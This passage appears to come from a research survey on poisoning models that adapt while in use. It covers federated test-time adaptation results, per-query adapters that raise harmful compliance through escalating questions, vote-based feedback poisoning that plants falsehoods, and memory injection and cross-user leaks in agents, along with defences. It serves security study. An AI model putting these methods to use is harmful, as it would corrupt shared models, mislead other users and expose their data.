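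| Benchmark | Method | No attack | Attack, no sharing | Attack, shared updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | TENT | 81.2% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C | CoTTA | 81.6% | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | TENT | 68.1% | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | CoTTA | 65.9% | 61.7% | 50.7% |

An attack can't reach clients that share nothing, yet CoTTA's accuracy still falls by 3 to 4 points in the "no sharing" column. The figures without an attack probably average over all ten clients instead of the five benign ones, which would account for some of the gap. Comparing the last two columns gives a fairer estimate of the attack's harm, about 3 to 4 points on CIFAR-10-C and 11 to 12 on CIFAR-100-C.

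CoTTA does no better than TENT here, although it held up well against the attack by Su and colleagues. *FedPoisonTTP* attributes this to CoTTA updating more of the model's parameters.

Knowing the real shared model instead of predicting it would have helped the attacker by only about half a point on either benchmark. The penalty that keeps features ordinary lowered the benign clients' accuracy by a further 3 points on CIFAR-100-C but slightly weakened the attack on CIFAR-10-C. Images crafted with DIA's loss had little effect on the benign clients.

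*FedPoisonTTP* also reports that a single malicious client causes a noticeable drop in performance. But this measurement includes the unaltered images in the malicious client's own batches, where the altered images directly distort the statistics, so it overstates the harm to other clients.

The experiments compared four ways of combining the clients' updates, and the results differed by at most about 0.3 points. None of the four was designed to withstand malicious clients, so an operator worried about this attack would also want results for methods that are, such as those based on medians.

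### Language models that learn from their users

Some language models now update their weights on the text they receive. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, tested chat models that take a small training step on each query, which changes an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The attacker asks a series of increasingly harmful questions and ends with a request that the model should refuse. Learning from the questions raised the rate at which four models complied by 13 percentage points on average, compared with answering the same questions with fixed weights. When the adapter learned from unrelated text instead, most of the increase disappeared.

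However, the adapter belongs to one conversation and the service discards it at the end, so the attacker influences only the answers they receive. Feng and colleagues also describe earlier work in which the model's weights return to their original values after each answer. There seems to be no published test of whether one user's queries can change another user's answers through weights that a language model updates while answering. A service that shared one adapter among its customers would create that possibility, because the shared parameters would carry the effect beyond the batch, as they do with TENT.

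The closest demonstration involves ordinary training. Many providers periodically retrain their models on users' upvotes and downvotes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the answer whenever it is false. After retraining, the model tends to repeat the falsehood to everyone. Its score on a general knowledge test barely moved (62.9%, compared with 63.2% before), so a routine quality check would not catch the change.

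Hillel and colleagues poisoned 10% of the 2,000 training examples in their experiments. When the attacker could write training examples directly, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open ones. An ordinary user can only vote on what the model says, so those figures are an upper bound on what such a user could achieve. Users share the model's parameters, and the effect lasts until further training removes it. But the provider decides when to train and can inspect the votes first, which an adapting classifier's operator has no time to do.

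Attackers can also poison shared memory. Some language-model agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools) store records of past interactions and look them up later. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) presents an attack in which any user can plant harmful records through ordinary queries. These records mislead the agent when it later serves someone else. The attack changes stored text rather than statistics or parameters, and the text stays until someone deletes it.

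*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments with synthetic users in which an agent disclosed one user's records to another because it searched a shared store. Dividing the store by user, filtering records by owner, and checking the owner before using a record each blocked the leak. These fixes resemble keeping separate adapted parameters for each account.
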